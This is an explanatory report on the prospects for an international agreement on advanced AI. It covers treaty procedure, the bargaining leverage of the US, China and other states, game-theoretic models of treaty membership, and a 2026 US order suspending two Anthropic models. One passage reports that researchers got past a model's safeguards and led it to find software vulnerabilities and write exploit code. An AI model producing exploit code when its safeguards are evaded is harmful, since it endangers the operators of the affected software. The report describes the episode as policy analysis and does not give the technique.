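# Whether states could conclude an international agreement on advanced AI, and which of them could sign it

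## What an international AI agreement is and how it takes effect

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they or companies under their jurisdiction will build or use artificial intelligence. The hardest agreements to conclude concern advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. Some proposals also cover superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which as far as anyone knows does not exist yet.

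*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, lists three reasons for governments to cooperate on AI as well as regulate it at home. First, AI chips come from a global supply chain, so checking who uses them and how requires several countries. Second, harm from AI crosses borders. Third, states that compete with one another may neglect safety if each has to act alone.

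### Kinds of instrument

International lawyers call any written agreement that binds states a treaty, whatever its title. In American law, the word covers only agreements that the Senate has approved. Many international texts are not legally binding. Governments that endorse a declaration, for instance, take on no legal duty.

| Instrument | What it obliges a state to do |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration | Nothing in law. The state takes a public position that others can later hold against it. |
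| Communication channel | Name a contact and answer. What the state reports is usually up to the state. |
| Framework convention | Accept general duties now and negotiate detailed protocols later, each of which it may refuse. |
| Treaty with specific duties | Do, or refrain from, the things listed, and change its own law where necessary. |
| Treaty with inspections | The same, and let outsiders check. |

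Nearly all AI diplomacy up to 2024 produced non-binding texts. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, lists several, including the recommendations of the OECD (2019) and UNESCO (2021), the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The first international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in September 2024.

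Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable form for AI, because states can join before they have agreed on the details. But they warn that many such conventions have achieved little. They therefore propose a hybrid with a wide scope and, from the start, specific obligations on the issues where states already agree.

Non-binding texts still have some influence. *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for the US Congress (Mulligan, 2023), gives the example of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, in which 35 nations made commitments on borders, human rights and security without any legal duty to keep them. Negotiators who want to avoid a legal duty should say so in the text, since the US State Department generally presumes that an agreement is binding unless there is clear evidence to the contrary.

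The choice of instrument is separate from the choice of institution. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, including scientific panels, joint research laboratories and agencies that enforce restrictions. A scientific panel can start work with only a declaration, while an agency that inspects data centres realistically needs a treaty.

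### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators first agree on a text, and governments sign it. For most modern treaties, signing means only that a government accepts the wording and intends to seek approval at home. Each state then follows the procedure its constitution requires. After that, the government ratifies the treaty by handing over a formal document in which the state consents to be bound. If there are only two parties, they exchange these documents, while parties to a larger treaty each send theirs to a depositary, often the United Nations.

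A treaty may not bind a state as soon as the state ratifies it. It enters into force when the conditions in its text are met. These may include a participation threshold, which delays the start until enough states, or states of enough weight, have joined. States that join after a treaty is in force usually have a short wait. A state becomes a party to the 1992 UN climate convention on the 90th day after it deposits its document, and to the Paris Agreement after 30 days.

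Signing alone changes little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but Mulligan notes that its courts and executive branch generally regard it as a statement of customary law. The gap between signature and ratification can last decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. It cannot enter into force until they and certain other states ratify it.

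A treaty binds only its parties. A state that stays outside can free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

Some agreements skip the wait and bind on signature, where no party needs its legislature's approval first. The United States uses that shortcut often.

### Approval in the United States

In US law, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president negotiates and can ratify only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Senators can attach conditions to their consent, and the president must accept these to ratify the treaty. If a condition is a reservation, which changes US obligations under the treaty, the other side must accept it too. The Senate could therefore change the terms of a treaty already negotiated with China. If the treaty required private companies to submit to audits, Congress would probably have to pass a law before American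 courts could enforce that requirement.

Presidents mostly avoid this route. By an estimate that Mulligan cites, more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds vote. Two kinds matter most for AI:

- A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. Congress does not vote on it.
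- A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law that both houses pass, before or after the negotiation. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way.

It is unclear which route an AI agreement would have to take, because no court has drawn the line between a treaty and the other two kinds of agreement. Arms control agreements have usually gone to the Senate, and senators have declared more than once that they will consider agreements that limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. A 1961 statute is a little looser and allows such limits by treaty or by further legislation. For example, both houses approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic arms as a congressional-executive agreement.

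Nobody has settled whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments. A president could probably set up a warning channel or endorse a testing method alone, but a cap on training would probably involve Congress in some way.

Leaving an agreement is much easier than joining one. A president can withdraw from a declaration or a sole executive agreement without anyone else's approval. NAFTA was a congressional-executive agreement, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that the president could withdraw from it without Congress because no statute forbade it. Some scholars disagreed, and no court ruled on the question.

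Approval by two-thirds of the Senate does little in practice to stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Constitution has no clause on withdrawal, and courts have declined to supply a rule (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's exit from the defence treaty with Taiwan. In 2002 a district court refused to rule on President Bush's exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992.

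The legal journal Just Security describes the mainstream view as being that a US president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval, provided the exit is lawful under international law. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees and argues that leaving should require the same degree of legislative approval as joining did. No court has adopted his rule. Congress could pass laws limiting withdrawal, but when it imposed a waiting period before any exit from the Open Skies Treaty, the Justice Department treated the law as an intrusion on presidential power.

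How the United States could rejoin a treaty it has left is less certain. Nevitt and Patel think a future president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote to rejoin the climate convention. According to a lawyer cited in *US will stand alone outside world's climate treaty*, published by the congressional environmental coalition SEEC, rejoining may be extremely difficult without a new two-thirds majority in the Senate.

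Senate approval of an AI treaty therefore gives the other parties less assurance than it appears to. It shows broad support at the time of the vote but does little to stop the next president from withdrawing. A notice period for withdrawal in the treaty itself, such as the climate convention's one year, may give the other parties more protection.

### The Senate after the November 2026 midterms

Republicans held 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47 before the 2026 midterms, according to *US midterm election results 2026* (Financial Express, 2026). After the last race, in Alaska, CBS News (2026) projected that the Senate meeting in January 2027 would have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats but don't belong to the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

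With all 100 senators present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans. But only a president can submit a treaty, and the next presidential term starts in January 2029. If President Trump submitted one and every Republican backed it, he would need 23 Democrats, up from 14 in the previous Senate. Either party can block a treaty alone, since that takes only 34 votes. The election has made it somewhat harder for Trump to get a treaty through the Senate, and it gives the Democrats more say over the conditions attached.

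The result may matter more for a congressional-executive agreement. Democrats also won the House, so they could pass the necessary law there without Republican votes. If the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule for ending debate on most bills, they would also need four Republican senators. They would then need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Approval in the European Union and China

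In the EU, the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, authorises the negotiation, signature and final conclusion of an agreement. It usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes an agreement that covers a field in which the two make law jointly. They jointly made the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so an agreement on how companies test models before selling them would almost certainly need Parliament's consent. For agreements that concern only foreign and security policy, the Council normally needs unanimity and Parliament has no vote.

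Competence, meaning the power to act, is divided between the EU and its member states. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts military systems. An agreement that covered both product testing and limits on military AI would probably need both the EU and its members as parties, and each member would ratify it by its own procedure. This can take many years. The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement in 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since 2017, but years later several member states had still not ratified it. However, no single officeholder can take the EU out of an agreement. When the EU gave notice in 2024 that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, the Council made the decision after Parliament had consented.

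Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee is a smaller body that meets about every two months while the full legislature is out of session. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law go to the committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many of the others.

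The Communist Party controls the legislature, so the Standing Committee is very unlikely to refuse an agreement that the Party's leaders want. But a Chinese signature does not guarantee ratification. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has not ratified it.

### What governments might promise each other

The commitments under discussion run roughly as follows, from the least a state gives up to the most:

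1. Incident warning. A government tells others when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm across borders. It gives up some secrecy and builds whatever it was going to build.
2. Testing standards. Governments agree on how to test models and accept each other's results. Each gives up some control over its own rules, and its companies have to let testers in.
3. A ban on particular uses, such as weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A state gives up a capability that it might want in a war, but it can still develop the underlying technology.
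4. Limits on training. A state gives up the freedom to build the most capable systems it can, or accepts that others may stop it.

A promise to test AI models commits governments only to a procedure. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Governments that agree on tests may therefore still disagree about what a result means.

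Most proposals limit training by compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply, and measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), but the limits vary widely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on such models. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare mostly start lower, at anywhere from 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the EU's figure, to 10²⁵.

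The rules that apply above the threshold matter at least as much as the threshold itself. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits and give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge is stricter. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban the development of any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. States also have more reason to insist on verification, the means of checking that other parties comply, when an agreement is stricter.

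This order is a judgement, and it fits a state with leading AI companies. A country where nobody plans a large training run gives up almost nothing by accepting a cap on them, and may find it harder to accept testing standards set by others. The order also won't hold in every case. For example, states would give up less by banning one use that no army wants than by accepting a thorough testing regime.

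The groups that might sign range from two governments to all the members of the United Nations. Four questions put them on the same footing:

1. Who would sign, and could they get the agreement approved at home?
2. What would they commit to, and in which kind of instrument?
3. What leverage holds the group together? Leverage is whatever a government can offer or withhold to change another government's decision to sign.
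4. Would the commitment reach the states where companies build the most capable AI? If the United States or China stays outside, the members need some other way to influence what happens there.

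## What each government can offer or withhold

The inputs to advanced AI come from perhaps a dozen countries, and a government's leverage depends largely on which inputs it controls. An input gives more leverage if it matters to the government that has to sign, if withholding it does little harm to the country that supplies it, and if the target would need years to find a replacement, but few inputs meet all three conditions well.

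Many of the measures a government can use as leverage are export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad or require a licence for it. Governments can use these controls to make offers as well as threats, since a government that refuses licences today can promise to grant them later.

### The United States

American companies design most of the world's AI chips and own most of the computing power those chips supply. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of global AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

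Figures by location are older. By Epoch AI's count, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025, and China hosted 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11%, based on Epoch's data on who owns the chips and measured by electrical power. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that China's share has fallen.

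The American lead in models is smaller. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The US government can withhold chips, rented computing power or AI models. Since October 2022 it has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have got round this partly by renting the same chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

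In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters will need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters will also need licences for all advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

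These controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing within a few years, according to *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). But by then Beijing had also barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

It is less clear how much the controls have slowed China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues against them on the grounds that they had cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built advanced models anyway. But if Chinese developers go to the trouble of renting American chips abroad, they presumably still want them. China also looks slow to replace those chips, as Europe 2031 assumes that it will have only about 15% of world compute by 2031. An offer to relax the controls should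 therefore be worth something to Beijing for several more years.

US allies have fewer alternatives to American technology than China does. The EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Noetra, Japan's national project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. If allies tried to build their own capacity, Brookings expects that Washington could respond with licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through its security relationships. Each threat would also give allies another reason to reduce their dependence.

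### China

China's strongest bargaining tool is its control over the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, mainly in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. China mines about 60% of the rare earths that go into magnets and makes almost 95% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. IEA figures cited by Enlit, an energy trade publication, show that China's share of refining fell from more than 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. China also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

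China can use rare earths to put pressure on almost any industrial economy, including the United States. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, describes China using its export controls against European companies and against Japan after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

Chinese companies also release models close to the frontier as open weights, which means anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. Brookings notes that these models cost users very little, which weakens the commercial case for other countries to build their own general-purpose models. Chinese models are an obvious fallback for a government that fears losing access to American ones. A threat to withhold them would be weak, though, because Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new models but could not take back those that people already have.

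Finally, China can open or close its market. For AI, this now mostly concerns chips, and it influences companies more readily than governments. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had a strong commercial interest in selling more chips to China and repeatedly argued that doing so would benefit the United States. But the US government still bans the sale of the most advanced ones.

### The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

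Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other essential machines and many of the chemicals. The Dutch and Japanese governments, along with the United States, already restrict what China can buy.

A ban on selling new chipmaking machines to China would take time to have an effect, because chip factories would keep the machines they already own. A ban on spare parts and servicing would have an effect sooner. Chinese companies would probably need years to match ASML's best machines. The bans would also cost the sellers money, since ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China.

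In principle, the Netherlands and Japan could also put pressure on the United States, whose chip industry depends on the same suppliers. Brookings advises middle powers against this because it would invite a confrontation. Both countries would also be vulnerable to US pressure, because ASML builds key parts of its light source in San Diego and US export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Some US senators want to go further and compel both countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

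Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. In principle, this gives Taiwan as much leverage as any government except perhaps the American one. But Taiwan relies on the United States for help against a Chinese attack, so it is very unlikely to cut off American chip designers. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which would keep it out of nearly any treaty. TSMC matters to an AI agreement mainly because somebody could count or restrict chips there. The company has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but moving most of its production there would take many years.

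South Korea's position is similar, though it could sign a treaty. Its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Nvidia could not ship its processors without that memory. The American company Micron also makes it, but could not quickly replace both Korean suppliers. Cutting off supply would damage South Korea's own largest exporters, and the country too depends on the United States for its defence. Its government is more likely to offer secure supply in return for access to chips and models than to threaten a cut-off.

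### The European Union, the United Kingdom, the Gulf states and India

The EU can withhold access to its market of about 450 million people. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. For uses of AI that the Act prohibits, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which may matter more to a company than the fine.

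According to Brookings, access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave. No company could quickly find another market as large and wealthy. But a company can also delay a product in Europe or withhold it, leaving Europeans without a tool they can't yet replace. The US government also objects to parts of the AI Act, so a large fine could lead to a trade dispute.

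The United Kingdom can offer the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the institute was among the groups that tried to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Developers value this work, and other governments without such a team might join an agreement partly to share in the results. Threatening to withhold this testing would give the United Kingdom little leverage, since the institute tests models largely by arrangement with the companies, which could turn to its American counterpart or to private testers.

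The Gulf states have money and cheap energy. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own stakes in leading American AI companies, and in 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Withholding the money would slow some projects, but American companies have plenty of other funding. Brookings expects five of these companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Data centres in the Gulf also need American chips, and the US government already requires licences to export them there. The region's energy is not entirely safe either. According to the IEA, the war in the Middle East led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted supplies of oil, gas and helium.

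India has more than 1.4 billion people, and no other market of that size is open to American developers. In 2020 the Indian government banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, which shows that it is willing to shut foreign companies out. If it banned American AI, developers would lose more in future users than in current income, because most Indians can pay little for a subscription. The ban would also cut Indian software companies off from tools that their foreign competitors use. India may have more influence through its power to give or withhold consent, since an agreement meant to represent developing countries would be less credible without India.

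### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the order as apparently the first export control on specific AI models rather than on the chips that run them.

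The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign users.

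Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

On 26 June the US government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and users worldwide regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings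 about misuse and computing power for official testing.

Allied politicians drew much the same lesson from the episode:

- Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify, according to Fortune (2026).
- Emmanuel Macron, the French president, welcomed the American recognition that such models can be dangerous. But he called the response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for France's own AI industry, as Newsday (2026) reports.
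- In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the central question for national defence was the country's own AI capability.
- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Australia, Britain, Canada and Singapore.
- A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder.

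Many of them called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, but the law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support him, since the order singled out no country and the government's letter to the company contained no known demand on an ally. But the allies are worried whatever the intent, because they learned that a US agency could remove a model from their hospitals and companies within hours, over a problem that had nothing to do with them.

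They can't do much about it soon. In early June, before the order, the Commission had proposed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years. The proposal was part of a €422 billion package, and the Commission has yet to settle how to fund it. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have only about 5% of world compute in 2031. Mistral, the French company on which many hopes rest, trails its American competitors. That leaves allies with older American models, Chinese open-weight models, or a negotiated right of access.

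G7 leaders discussed such a right within days, in the form of access for "trusted partners". This may be the episode's most useful result for an international agreement. Cutting everyone off also hurts American users and companies, so the United States could hardly do it often. Guaranteeing access to the best models for countries that sign and keep an agreement would require little from the United States, and no other government can match that reward. However, the US government would have to be willing to bind itself, and developers would need a way to tell one country's users from another's.

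### China's rare-earth controls

China has used its mineral exports as leverage in disputes with the United States. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths. Some carmakers abroad cut or temporarily stopped production.

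The October 2025 rules went much further, applying to products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value, and to some made with Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods in response to the rules.

Neither side carried out its threat in full. Caixin's *China-U.S. Rare Earth Truce Buys Time as Washington Hunts New Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. China paused the October rules and, soon after, the ban on gallium and the other metals. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that the United States paused a rule that would have extended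 its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. The United States also dropped the 100% tariff and, according to the White House account in Fortune (2025), paused some existing tariffs for another year.

China traded one export control for another but kept its April 2025 licensing system, which the White House seems to have accepted. In October 2025 US officials said that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) points out that US officials no longer made that claim after the two leaders met again in May 2026.

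In November 2026 China extended the pauses in its export controls by only two months. The October rules are now suspended until 10 January 2027, the day the wider trade truce expires, and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who stresses that ordinary licensing remains and that China still forbids sales to the US military. Short extensions let Beijing keep threatening to reimpose the controls while the two sides negotiate. The day after the second extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

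The evidence is mixed on whether the threat has softened American policy on AI chips. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Yet the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres during the truce, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. China has probably used its minerals to gain delays and some caution from Washington, but not an end to the chip controls.

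China's leverage over rare earths also weakens as China uses it, because buyers invest in other sources. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would take about $60 billion over a decade, which is small compared with the value of the production at risk. Buyers could also bear higher prices, since tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. But outside China, refineries cost more to build and run, and the magnet factories planned there could use only about a third of the rare earths that mines there should produce by 2035. Stockpiles can cover a short interruption, but China will probably still be able to use a long one as leverage into the 2030s.

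China wanted relief from tariffs and export controls, and the United States was reacting to a security worry at one company. Neither was trying to get the other to accept limits on AI. Each has shown that it can quickly hurt the other's industries or users, but neither has tested whether it could use that power to secure a lasting promise about AI.

### The levers compared

The replacement times in this table are rough judgements. They assume that the target starts looking for an alternative at once.

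| Party | Lever | Whom it can move | Time to replace it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips and cloud computing | China and nearly all allies | Beyond 2031 for most | Lost sales; China can rent chips abroad |
| United States | Access to the best models | Allies above all | Years for equal quality; days for a weaker substitute | Hard to aim at one country; pushes allies to diversify |
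| China | Rare earths, magnets and gallium | The United States, Europe, Japan | About a decade for magnets | Each use speeds up investment elsewhere |
| China | Open-weight models | Countries without leading developers | Months, with somewhat better or dearer models | Cannot recall released models |
| China | Its market for chips | American chip companies | No market of similar size | Has not changed the US ban on the best chips |
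| Netherlands and Japan | Chip-making machines and materials | China; in theory the United States | Years | Lost Chinese sales; US rules cover some of the equipment |
| Taiwan | Making the leading chips | Every AI developer | Many years | Needs US protection; could sign almost no treaty |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | American chip designers; China | Several years | Would harm its own main exporters |
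| European Union | Market access, fines, withdrawal of models | AI companies, and Washington through them | No quick substitute | Europeans could lose the products; US retaliation |
| United Kingdom | Skilled testing of models | Developers and smaller governments | Months to a few years | Relies largely on companies' cooperation |
| Gulf states | Investment and energy | AI companies that need capital or power | Months for money, years for power | Need US chip licences; exposed to regional war |
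| India | Users, and standing among developing countries | AI companies; sponsors of a worldwide agreement | No open market of similar size | Low income per user; few substitutes at home |

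## Why earlier treaties gained or lost the states they needed

A government that can benefit from an agreement without joining it needs a reason to join. The economist Scott Barrett has modelled how far this free-riding limits a treaty's membership.

### Ten states deciding whether to join

Suppose ten equal states each decide whether to give up a dangerous technology. Each state that gives it up adds 3 points to the score of every state, itself included, but loses 10 points. Each state ends with 0 points if none of them gives the technology up, and 30 − 10 = 20 if they all do.

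No state will give up the technology alone, because it would gain 3 points and lose 10. Whatever the other nine states do, a state is 7 points better off keeping the technology.

A treaty changes this, but only up to a point. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, assumes that members choose what is best for them as a group and then keep their promises. With the numbers above, restraint by the members gives these results:

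| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | no outsiders |

When a treaty has four members, each gets 2. If one left, the other three would do better with no treaty and would drop it. The leaver would then fall from 2 to 0, so none of the four wants to leave. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that a coalition that responds to an exit by doing less punishes itself as well as the leaver.

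A fifth state stays out because it would get 5 points as a member and already gets 12 as an outsider. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and the ten states together get 80 points instead of the 200 they could have had.

In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, the ratio is about 3.3, so four of the ten states join. If restraint cost 28, all ten would join, but each would gain only 2. Barrett concludes that a voluntary treaty can keep all the world's states as members only when they have little to gain from it.

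Penalties can change that. If outsiders lose 8 points, the fifth state gets 4 points (12 − 8) by staying out and 5 by joining, so it joins. Each later state also gains 1 point by joining, so all ten become members and get 20 points each. Any penalty above 7 points has this effect, because a state gains 7 by staying out when there is no penalty.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the harm the penalty does to the states that impose it. If each of the four members loses more than 2 points by ending trade with six outsiders, they would be better off without the treaty, unless the outsiders gave in quickly. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

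Trade penalties also hurt more when more states impose them. Suppose there are ten states, and an outsider loses 1 point for each member that stops trading with it. Four members can impose a penalty of only 4, which is too small to attract a fifth, but eight can impose a penalty of 8, which is enough to bring in the last two. The same treaty could stay at four members or reach ten, depending on what each state expects the others to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that linking trade to a shared benefit creates, at best, a coordination problem.

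A participation threshold can help with that problem. If the treaty takes effect only when eight states have joined, no state risks restraining itself in a group that is too small. Raising the threshold to all ten, so that a single refusal would sink the treaty, probably wouldn't prevent free-riding. If one state refused, the other nine could still get 17 each by going ahead without it, so they would probably write a new treaty, and the refusing state can foresee this. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their threshold requires, which suggests that thresholds mostly help states to coordinate and do less to deter free-riders.

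The model also treats all states as equal, but in AI, what the United States and China do matters far more than what eight others do. It assumes that members comply, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that governments will sign an AI safety agreement and secretly continue development.

### Two rivals

Suppose two rivals each get 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, the other gets 0. The outcome then depends on what the lone racer gets.

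If a government that races alone gets 4, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both governments race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back.

If a lone racer gets only 2, each side does best by doing what the other does. A government restrains itself and gets 3 if it trusts its rival to do the same, and otherwise races to avoid getting 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. An agreement with good verification could supply that trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a government that trusts its rival still does better by racing.

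Which of these games the two governments are playing depends on what they believe about the technology. Suppose that winning alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control. A government that is certain of keeping control expects a payoff of 4 from winning alone, and one that puts the chance at 50% expects 2. Restraint becomes worth considering when that chance falls below 75%, which brings the expected payoff below 3.

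Both governments need to have these doubts. If one is confident that winning is safe, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will then race too, even if it fears AI, since 1 is better than 0.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also models the AI race as a choice facing two blocs, where an uncoordinated race risks a catastrophe that severely harms both. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong.

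MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, thinks that a shared fear could unite the United States and China, as Nazi Germany united Churchill and Stalin. But Churchill and Stalin had nothing to gain from a German victory, whereas the United States and China each hope to obtain the superintelligence they would be uniting against. MIRI accepts that the threat is less clear than a hostile army and expects it to become clearer.

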